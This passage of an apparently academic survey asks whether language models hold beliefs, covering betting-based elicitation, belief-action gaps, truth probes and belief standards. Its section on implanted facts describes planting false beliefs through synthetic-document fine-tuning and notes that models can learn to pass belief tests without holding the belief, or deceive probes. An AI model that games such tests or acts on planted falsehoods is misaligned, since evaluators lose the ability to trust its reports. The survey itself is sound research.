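The false statements in the first two rows were claims the historical figure would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. The statements behind the 0.28 in the last row denied or endorsed historical atrocities, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Still, Sturgeon and colleagues show that a model can speak convincingly as Darwin while its activations barely change, so its answers in that role are poor evidence of what the weights represent as true. Other kinds of training change both the answers and the activations.

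If the believer is a persona, one conversation can contain two believers in succession. Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation that led it to call itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten replies when asked who it was. After they edited the stored activations from its earlier turns, it called itself a language model all ten times. A difficulty for this view is that the later persona can access everything the earlier one stored. Most people would say that Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after a brain injury, remained the same person, partly because he kept his memories.

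### Which answers can be pooled

Each candidate allows researchers to combine different answers into one distribution.

| Believer | Answers to combine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Answers from many wordings, contexts and roles | Deciding how much each context should count |
| One conversation | Repeated replies to the same transcript | The result applies only to that point in that conversation |
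| A persona | Answers from any context in which the same persona is active | Identifying the persona without using the answers |

If researchers attribute the belief to the weights, the result depends on which contexts they use and how much each one counts. In the example with two wordings, A has a probability of 0.50 if both count equally, but 0.74 if the first counts for 80%. Researchers could count each wording in proportion to how often users send it, but those proportions describe the users and could change while the weights stayed the same.

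If the believer is a single conversation, asking for the capital of France in 100 fresh conversations surveys 100 believers once each. To measure one believer's credence, researchers would have to return to the same point in one conversation and sample the next reply repeatedly, so that every reply starts from practically the same internal state. Asking the question 100 times in a row in one conversation would not work, because the input for each new answer would include the earlier answers.

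Combining answers by persona requires a way to tell when the persona is active. If researchers sorted conversations by the answers they contained, each persona would look consistent simply because of how the conversations were sorted. Directions in a model's activations that correspond to personality traits might provide an independent test. But Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence for definite boundaries between personas only partial. They also distinguish a persona that exists across all of a model's conversations from one confined to a single conversation. The second kind would again limit researchers to repeated replies within that conversation.

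There may be no single correct choice of who holds the belief. *The Artificial Self* (2026) argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model or the persona. Researchers can avoid choosing too early by keeping the answers from each context separate, building a system of spheres for each context, and attributing to the weights only the beliefs that appear in all of them. "Paris is the capital of France" would probably qualify if the contexts were all ordinary questions, but not if some were determined attempts to talk the model out of it. Researchers therefore have to list the contexts they used when they make any claim about what the weights believe.

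## Beliefs inferred from choices and other behaviour

A model might answer "Paris" whenever it is asked for the capital of France, yet book a hotel in Lyon for a traveller who has business at a French ministry. On several philosophical accounts, a belief is a pattern in what a believer does as well as what it says, so the booking matters as much as the answer.

### Dispositions, interpretation and quasi-belief

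Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to have certain tendencies, or dispositions. Sleeping people still believe that Paris is the capital of France, since they would say so if someone woke them and asked. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a narrow version of the view from a wide one. The wide version, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends, also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised when the belief turns out to be false. On this version, a system with only some of the usual dispositions is a borderline believer.

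Interpretationism, which philosophers associate with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, attributes beliefs and desires together. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) defines it roughly as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that all viable interpretationist and narrow dispositionalist theories attribute beliefs to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act.

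The assumption of rationality is necessary because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour, as the computer scientist Bryan Wilder points out in a blog post. The model that booked the hotel in Lyon might believe that Lyon is the capital, or it might believe that Paris is the capital and want the traveller to miss the meeting.

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, makes the common objection that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. Even a thermostat can be interpreted as believing that the room is cold and wanting it warmer.

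Chalmers avoids this dispute with the term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes *p* if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing *p*, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Chalmers explains that this is exactly the interpretationist definition of belief, but he uses it to define a new word, not as a theory of belief (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Someone who thinks that real belief requires consciousness can therefore agree that a model quasi-believes that Paris is the capital of France.

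Decision theorists often use "belief" in a similarly thin sense, to mean a probability distribution that helps explain choices. In Jessica Hullman's satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a speaker who uses the word this way tries one substitute for it after another, dropping each when the audience objects. The speaker also makes the serious point that the probabilities people report often violate the probability axioms too.

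### Measuring belief with bets

Frank Ramsey showed in the 1920s how to work out an agent's credences and utilities (how much it values each outcome) from its preferences among bets. For example, we could use those preferences to work out how confident an agent is that a composer was born in town A.

1. **Find an event the agent considers as likely as not.** The agent prefers £100 to nothing, but does not care whether a coin toss pays the £100 on heads or on tails. Its credence in heads is therefore 0.5.
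2. **Measure what the prizes are worth to it.** Let nothing have a utility of 0 and £100 a utility of 1. If the agent is indifferent between £40 for certain and a coin toss for £100 or nothing, £40 has a utility of 0.5. If it is also indifferent between £65 for certain and a coin toss for £100 or £40, £65 has a utility of 0.75.
3. **Offer a bet on the question.** The bet pays £100 if the composer was born in A and nothing otherwise. If the agent is indifferent between this bet and £65 for certain, its credence in A is 0.75.

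An observer who skipped the second step and assumed that the agent values money in proportion to its amount would have inferred a credence of 0.65.

In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage extended the method to all of an agent's choices. He treated each act as assigning an outcome to every possible state of the world. As Wilder summarises Savage's theorem, an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences must act as if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution, which we can call its belief. Savage's states play the same role as possible worlds, so choices could in principle supply a probability for every world. However, the method assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state. An agent that enjoyed winning more when the answer was A would seem more confident in A than it was.

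It is unclear what would count as a prize for a language model, or whether it wants anything. Researchers can specify a goal in the prompt or estimate the model's utilities from its choices. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did both. They offered models contracts for programming tasks, with a simulated payment of $1 for success and a penalty of $1 for failure. For each of nine contracts, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept.

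Barkan and colleagues found that every model's decisions were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility, given its own estimates of its chance of success. Those estimates were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the contracts, although its stated chance of success fell much less. They interpret this as strong risk aversion, but the credence behind its choices may instead have fallen further than the one it stated. Varying the payments for the same tasks would help to separate the two explanations, much as Ramsey's second step does.

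### One hidden number for each case

Wilder and the economist Alex Smolin took a more general approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, published in September 2026. They treat a model's degree of belief about a yes-or-no question as a hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. Each answer or decision reflects z imperfectly. If the model has a belief in the interpretationist's sense, an observer should be able to estimate z from some of its responses and use that estimate to predict the others.

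For a yes-or-no decision j, the link is

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where a_j = 1 means that the model takes the action and logit(z) is the natural logarithm of the odds, z / (1 − z). The number α_j reflects how readily the model takes the action, and β_j how sharply its choice depends on z. Suppose β is 3 and α is ln 8, or about 2.08. The odds of taking the action are then 8 times the cube of the odds of z:

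| z | Odds of z | Odds of taking the action | Probability of taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.33 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |

This model's decision threshold is one third, the point at which it is equally likely to act or not. A larger β would make its choice switch more abruptly at the threshold. When the prompt asks for a probability, the model reports a figure that varies around z, and this fixes z's scale.

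Without these restrictions, the approach could fit any pattern of responses, because a single real number can encode any pattern if the links are complicated enough. Unlimited impossible worlds can similarly represent any credences. Requiring β to be positive means a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely.

### Why a bet and a threshold should agree

Smolin and Wilder asked a model for the same decision in three ways. Suppose the model has to decide whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease, and p is its credence that the patient has the disease.

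- **Threshold.** The prompt tells the model to screen the patient if p is at least 33.3%.
- **Bet.** The model gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. The expected gain is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above one third.
- **Costs.** Missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient. Not screening has an expected cost of 2p and screening has an expected cost of 1 − p, so screening is better when p is above one third.

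A model with p = 0.4 should therefore screen the patient in the first and third versions and accept the bet in the second. In general, odds of r to 1 correspond to a threshold of 1/(r + 1). The experiment also used odds of 4, 9 and 19 to 1, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%. The equivalence holds only for an agent that values every point equally. A risk-averse model could reasonably refuse the bet at p = 0.4.

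### Predicting choices that the observer has not seen

The full set of prompts asked for 16 responses about each case. One was a numerical probability, and two were choices among five descriptions or ranges of likelihood. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions: one with no stated rule, and four in each of the three forms. Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney screening.** The model read the medical and personal details of a participant in a US health survey.
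- **Werewolf.** In this game, players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The model read a partial transcript and judged whether a particular player was one.
- **Survey experiments.** The model read descriptions of two conditions in a social science experiment and judged whether the first would produce a higher average result.

They tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and estimated α and β from some of the cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the three reports of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of differing responses that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 across the three domains, and z explained roughly 60 to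 90% of the variation in responses. Concordance was much lower for less capable models.

Adding a second hidden number or using more flexible links barely improved the predictions. So within each domain, the responses appear to reflect a single degree of belief rather than, say, separate ones for reports and bets.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder estimated the links from two of the three forms of question and predicted decisions in the third, which the observer had never seen. They did the same across domains, and then tested a new form and a new domain together. Predictions for the most capable models remained highly accurate even in the combined test, while those for weaker models became much worse. This transfer is the strongest evidence in the study for a belief-like state, because a statistical pattern confined to one kind of prompt would not predict decisions in another.

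For the best models, the stated probability alone gave the observer more than 90% of the predictive performance it got from all the other responses. This supports using stated probabilities to measure belief in capable models, even though stated confidence has performed poorly in many studies of accuracy. In weaker models, the stated probability was a worse guide, and the same belief often led to different decisions when the choice took a different form. These models tended to need a higher z to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action. The strongest models showed few such differences.

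The study is narrower than its title might suggest. The prompt contained the evidence for each judgment, and the model reasoned before every response, so the experiment measures opinions the model forms on the spot, not what it has believed about Paris since training. A simple program that calculated a patient's risk and compared it with the stated threshold would also pass the test. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

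### Beliefs that form during reasoning

The same method can test whether a belief comes from a model's weights or from one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain. For each case, they sampled five separate pieces of reasoning without asking for a number, then five probability estimates after each piece.

Estimates for the same case were more alike when they followed the same reasoning, and the choice of reasoning typically explained about half of the variation. Pooling the estimates would hide these differences, as pooling answers across wordings does.

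In a further test, an observer predicted a model's decisions from its reports, and its reports from its decisions. Predictions were usually better when the report and decision followed the same reasoning, but they were still better than chance when the reasoning differed. Conversations with the same weights therefore start with similar tendencies and can reach different opinions as the model reasons, even without new evidence. AGM cannot represent this kind of change, because an AGM agent already believes everything that follows from its beliefs.

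### Conflicts between stated beliefs and actions

Other experiments have found models acting against the probabilities they state. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, then had them bet at the odds implied by the site's forecasts. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet against it when the odds imply 70%. No model bet in line with its own belief more than 79% of the time under any version of the test. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet the wrong way more than half the time, although most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin.

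Some of the conflict may reflect a change of belief between the question and the bet. The models received the market's forecast only when they bet, and the prompt described the market as fair. A reasonable agent might revise its opinion towards a fair market's forecast.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models decline to answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models almost never declined, however large the penalty. The table gives results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, with scores scaled to the size of the penalty.

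| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score if its stated confidence had decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

Every one of these models would have done better by following its stated confidence, so its stated doubts contained useful information that it did not use when choosing. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. An observer who saw only their choices might conclude that they were nearly certain of everything.

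The result is compatible with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model stands by its answer. A model can be more likely to answer when it is more confident and still answer far too often. In Smolin and Wilder's terms, its β would be positive but its α would be much too high for the stated penalty.

Conflicts also occur when the action has an immediate effect. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-20b moved through a maze drawn in text. In three examples, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still moved in that direction. The study also used probes to estimate what the model believed about its position, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. By these estimates, the expected value the model lost by not taking the best move given its beliefs fell from 0.467 before reasoning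 to 0.268 afterwards. However, the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, with four directions to choose from. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from misjudging what the model was trying to reach.

### Testing reports without knowing the utilities

Researchers can compare a model's beliefs with its actions without assuming what its preferences are. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives two conditions that must hold if a stated probability is the belief behind a model's decisions.

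The first condition is that the stated probability must include everything the model's decisions reveal about the facts. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model used information in its decisions that the 30% figure left out. The second condition is that as the stated probability of the disease rises, decisions must shift towards the actions that are relatively more valuable if the patient has it.

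Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. Every model failed the first condition on every task, but the stronger models failed by small margins. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama. The models clearly violated the second condition in only one of the 16 combinations of model and task.

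Passing both tests would show only that, on those tasks, the model behaves like some roughly rational agent who believes the stated probability. It would not prove that this probability is the model's real belief. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

### Whether stronger models remove the conflict

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) found that models' stated beliefs about trust did not match how they acted in a simulated trust game, and suggested that reasoning models might be more consistent. Later results mostly support that suggestion. With some reasoning, the strongest models now show little conflict between their stated beliefs and their actions in simple, well-defined tasks.

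The clearest evidence comes from *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave models a list of examples from which the correct probability could be calculated, then asked separately for the probability and for a decision with stated costs. This separates losses caused by a wrong belief from losses caused by not following the belief. In the simplest tasks, neither source caused any losses for GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, or for Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. In harder tasks, wrong beliefs caused most of these models' losses.

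With medium reasoning, GPT-5.5 reliably chose the action implied by a probability, but without reasoning it did so only 87 to 90% of the time, even when the prompt supplied the probability.

Gemini 3 Flash made no errors in these simple tasks but followed its stated confidence in only 40% of its decisions about Humanity's Last Exam. The tasks differed, and the reasoning settings may have too. The simple tasks required the model to work out a probability from examples and apply an explicit rule, while the exam required it to assign low confidence to its own answer and withhold it, despite a strong tendency to answer questions. Greater capability has reduced the conflict between stated confidence and decisions, but success on explicit decision problems doesn't guarantee that a model will act on its low confidence in other tasks.

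### One proposition or many

Doxastic logic relates many propositions to one another but does not cover action. The hidden-number model does connect what a language model says with what it does, but it covers only one yes-or-no question at a time. As with sampled answers, separate degrees of belief that Paris is the capital and that parliament sits there do not determine the probability that both are true. To find that probability, we would have to offer the language model bets on combinations of the two statements, as Savage's theory requires.

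Bets could also help recover a plausibility ordering. In the composer example, a *called-off* bet on B pays 1 if the answer is B and nothing if it is C or D, but refunds the stake if the answer is A. Its fair price is the probability of B given that A is wrong, which is about 0.56. An experimenter could compare the price a model accepts with the answers the model gives after it learns that A is wrong. None of Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts is a bet of this kind, so this extension is untested.

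Choices do not directly reveal full beliefs either. A model can recommend screening a patient with a 10% chance of kidney disease without believing that the patient is ill, because missing a case would be harmful. The probability needed to justify acting changes with the stakes, so no single choice shows how high a credence must be to count as a full belief. An observer would still need one of the rules for turning probabilities into full beliefs.

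### Belief or a habit of speech

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly tested models on questions chosen so that ambiguity or indifference couldn't explain a contradiction. Leading models rarely contradicted themselves, whereas models with further training on a narrow task often did. Stable answers make it easier to attribute a belief, but they aren't enough, because a recording of someone saying "Paris" is also stable. Repeated answers to one question don't show whether a model has a belief about France or just a habit of following certain words with "Paris".

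Varying the type of question can test whether a model's answers reflect only a habit tied to one wording. Such a habit should fail when the experimenter asks for a bet or a choice between costs instead of a probability. The transfer between question types in Smolin and Wilder's experiment counts against such a habit in the most capable models. But those choices were also sampled answers, and the model neither won nor lost anything when it wrote that it would accept a bet. The behaviour of agents that run programs or spend money would be closer to what dispositionalists usually mean by action.

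Even good choices can come from something narrower than a belief, such as a learned shortcut from evidence to action. Sun and colleagues trained models by rewarding only correct decisions. The models' decisions improved more than their stated probabilities did, perhaps because the models had learned such a shortcut. An observer who inferred beliefs from those decisions alone would credit the models with accurate beliefs that they could not report.

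For a narrow dispositionalist, a habit that guided a model's answers, bets and plans across new situations, and changed appropriately with the evidence, would be a belief. Representationalists disagree because they hold that belief depends on what is inside the believer, so two models could make all the same choices while only one of them had the belief. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore examine both the internal representations of models and their dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*

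## Beliefs read from internal activations

Suppose a user tells a model to pretend that Lyon is the capital of France, and it then names Lyon as the capital in all 100 samples. These samples don't show whether the model still treats Paris as the real capital, because they record only the model's outputs. To find out, representationalists would look at its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Researchers can record and alter all of these numbers, which nobody can do with the activity of a human brain.

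*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that cleverer prompts wouldn't solve this problem, because the model can base its reply on anything the prompt includes or leaves out.

### How a truth probe works

A truth probe estimates from a model's activations whether the statement the model has just read is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train one in the usual way:

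1. **Collect labelled statements.** One of their sets contains 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true.
2. **Record the activations.** The model reads each sentence, and the experimenters save the activations at the final full stop, where the network can combine information from the whole sentence. Each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B supplies 4,096 numbers.
3. **Fit a classifier.** At a given layer, they subtract the average activations from each sentence's activations to get a list h. They then find the weights w that best predict the labels from Pr(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)). Here w·h means multiplying each number in w by the matching number in h and adding up the results.
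4. **Test the classifier on new statements.** These include sentences of the same kind that the experimenters held back, then sentences of other kinds.

The probe's input is the model's activations, not the sentence itself. Its weights define a "truth direction" in activation space. For example, if a model has only two activations and the probe has weights w = (2, −1), a statement with activations h = (1, 0.5) has w·h = 1.5, so the probe gives it a probability of 0.82.

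Researchers can test whether the model uses this direction by shifting the activations along it and watching the output. Subtracting 0.6 × w from the example changes h to (−0.2, 1.1) and lowers the probe's probability to 0.18. If the model relies on the direction when judging truth, it should now tend to treat the statement as false.

The probe's output of 0.82 is the probability it assigns to the statement being true, which may differ from the model's credence. Every training label is either "true" or "false", so the number partly reflects how cleanly the classifier separates the training statements. To treat it as a credence, researchers would need further evidence, for example that the model accepts bets at the corresponding odds.

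### The four standards

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether an internal representation is enough like a belief to count as one. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires that the beliefs a probe finds be mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answers, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. Poulis and colleagues' probes for simple statements about cities pass easily, with almost perfect scores from the early layers onwards. Their probe for sums with three operations, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", does poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct (guessing would score 0.5). This counts as a failure only if we expect the model to do such sums without writing anything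 down.

Accuracy alone can't identify belief, because researchers have to train probes on settled facts. Nearly all such facts are also widely accepted and easy to check online, so a probe may detect one of those properties instead of truth. The wording of the statements can also give the labels away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. The useful measure is

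(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the ceiling is 0.9, a score of 0.6 is two thirds of the way up from a floor of 0, but only a quarter of the way up from a floor of 0.5. Garg reanalysed four well-known probing studies, including one on truth, and found that the input text alone largely explained some of their results.

*Coherence* requires the beliefs to be consistent, or nearly so, and to extend to logical combinations of statements. In the middle layers of Llama, the probe trained on simple city statements also works on negations and on pairs of statements joined by "and". In layers 4 to 10, the same kind of probe fails badly, and tends to give high scores to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

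*Uniformity* requires one method of reading beliefs to work across subjects. A probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on sums with one operation separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. A probe trained to check how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was available, but in a form that the probe trained on pairs could not detect. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement because a model might track truth differently in each subject, and researchers would then have no general way to read its beliefs.

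*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Suppose we shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then ask the model what to take out in the rain. The representation passes if the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, and fails if the advice never changes, however accurate the probe is. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that shifting a model's activations towards "this answer is correct" made it less likely to retract the answer, while shifting them the other way made a retraction much more likely.

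Use is hard to test more broadly because the effect of a belief depends on what else is going on in the model. An honest model and a deceptive one could rely on the same belief about Paris to give opposite answers.

### How coherence compares with doxastic logic

Coherence is the standard closest to doxastic logic. By this standard, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should receive the same value, as they do when a proposition is a set of worlds. Extending beliefs to combinations with "and", "or" and "not" corresponds to defining belief for every set of worlds. Herrmann and Levinstein require credences to satisfy the probability axioms, which also underlie the coherence test for sampled answers.

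But the coherence standard requires less than KD45 or AGM. It requires only approximate consistency, so a model may miss distant consequences of its beliefs. It doesn't cover beliefs about beliefs, so it has no counterpart to axioms 4 and 5. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how a model's beliefs at one time should relate to its later beliefs. A representation could therefore meet all four standards without containing a plausibility ordering.

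A perfectly coherent representation may also not be a belief. Truth in a given possible world, even one where Lyon is the capital of France, obeys every law of logic and probability, so a probe that detected it would pass every test of coherence. To show that the model treats that world as the actual one, we also need evidence that the representation is accurate and that the model uses it.

### What early probes got wrong

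Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early methods in 2023. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements, while Burns and colleagues avoided labels by searching for a direction with roughly coherent values. Both methods failed when the statements contained negations. On one set of common facts, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's method fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

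Bürger and colleagues later explained this failure by proposing that activations contain two truth-related directions. One, t_G, marks truth in every sentence. The other, t_P, marks truth in affirmative sentences but reverses in negated ones. Apart from an average, a statement's activations are then

τ × t_G + τ × p × t_P,

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one.

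A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns roughly the sum t_G + t_P. A negated sentence scores τ × (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) along this direction. If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe labels true negated sentences false and false ones true. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance on negated sentences.

Poulis and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. At layer 7, where probes get negations backwards, t_P accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variation in activations and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounts for about 33%, and in the middle layers t_G accounts for more than t_P. Researchers can therefore avoid much of the original failure by choosing a later layer, or by training on both affirmative and negated sentences and using only t_G.

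The repaired probes do well on simple facts. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues' classifier identified clear truths and lies with 94% accuracy in Llama 3 8B. *Social Priors* (2026) used t_G in 15 models and found AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00 on 200 new statements. But when the cut-off was set so that only 1% of false statements were classed as true, the median probe recognised only half of the true ones. A probe can therefore rank statements well without making clear which ones the model fully believes.

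Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement can also turn the truth direction almost at right angles to the original for simple facts. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) found that probes still transferred poorly to statements generated by language models, the kind researchers would need to compare with sampled answers.

Models that reason step by step pose a further difficulty because the relevant information may appear at different points in the text. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict final answers before the models finished reasoning. Ordinary linear probes did little better than chance, but probes that combined activations from many tokens succeeded.

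### A test of all four standards

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models directly against Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, and probes on individual attention heads, which move information from one token to another.

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
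| Accuracy | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Training on varied data gives truth directions that are consistent across subjects |
| Use | Shifting activations along the probe's direction reliably changes behaviour |

The results were especially encouraging for attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays in a system.

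This is much better than the 2023 results, especially on use, since a direction that only happened to match the labels would not be expected to control behaviour. The coherence result matters most for possible-worlds models, but it is only moderate, and one small incoherence is enough to rule out an exact set of worlds. The uniformity result also depends on varied training data. A probe trained on many subjects might combine several truth-related features into one direction, so the most convincing test is on subjects left out of its training.

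### Implanted facts

Most probe experiments use true beliefs, because researchers can check them. Implanting a false belief is a harder test, since the experimenter knows both the falsehood and how the model learned it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B one false fact at a time, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared stating the fact in the prompt, editing particular weights, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. To make the documents, they had a language model expand a detailed description of a world where the fact was true into 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts. They then fine-tuned Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

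They first tested whether the falsehood spread to related questions. A model that believes the false baking temperature should use it when writing code for a smart oven and account for extra oven wear when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and fine-tuning usually produced such effects, but weight editing did not.

Next, they challenged the models. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the falsehood for four turns. Models that had learned the falsehood from a prompt often gave it up, while fine-tuned models usually kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. One such exception, a model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text. On Stalnaker's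 proposal, this model would have two belief states, each guiding different tasks.

Slocum and colleagues also compared the false facts with ordinary knowledge inside the models. A truth probe trained on general knowledge usually classified the implanted statement as true and the real fact as false, except for the most implausible falsehoods. It did the same for prompted models, although their apparent beliefs collapsed when challenged. A probe can therefore classify a statement as true even when the model's belief in it is very shallow.

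For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to tell false facts from true ones. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the fine-tuned ones about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier news events. Even successful detection doesn't show that the model disbelieved the falsehoods. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have detected traces of that difference.

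In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe whatever fact appeared in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, stating the relevant fact before each document. They tested it on new facts and counted how often it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

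They also used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations from the middle layers into words. When the original model read a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in the translation. When the fine-tuned model read it, these words were no more prominent than for a true fact. This is relevant to whether the model revised its beliefs or only supposed the new facts, because a model that only supposes Lyon is the capital might still internally represent the statement as false. But the fine-tuned model gave up its new facts more readily under pressure than models trained on one fact each, so the absence of these words does not by itself establish belief.

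Reinforcement learning raised the rate further by rewarding the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this also makes the rate less trustworthy, because the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, and a model can learn to pass such a test without acquiring the belief.

### Friedman and Duede's objection

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the four standards can't distinguish belief from *acceptance*. To accept something is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. For example, a defence lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent. Like beliefs, acceptances can be accurate and fairly coherent, cover many subjects and guide what someone says.

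Beliefs change with the evidence but not with the context, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does. Friedman and Duede think researchers would have to test a model with separate belief states in the same way, since a probe used in one context would find only one of those states.

They support this with a comparison from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects through distortions in the electric field around them. Biologists who applied signals to the whole fish learned how it avoids interference from other fish. They tried more localised signals only after observing how the fish catch prey, and these revealed a filtering mechanism they had missed. Friedman and Duede argue that research on a model's internals should likewise start from its behaviour in many settings. They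 doubt that such research provides the largest part of the explanation, but they don't dismiss it.

The objection is persuasive against a single probe reading, and the prompted models in Slocum and colleagues' experiment illustrate it. But researchers can use probes while they vary the context. To test for acceptance, they could keep the evidence the same, raise the stakes, and check whether the probe's reading changes with the model's decision. If only the decision changes, that would be some evidence of a stable belief.

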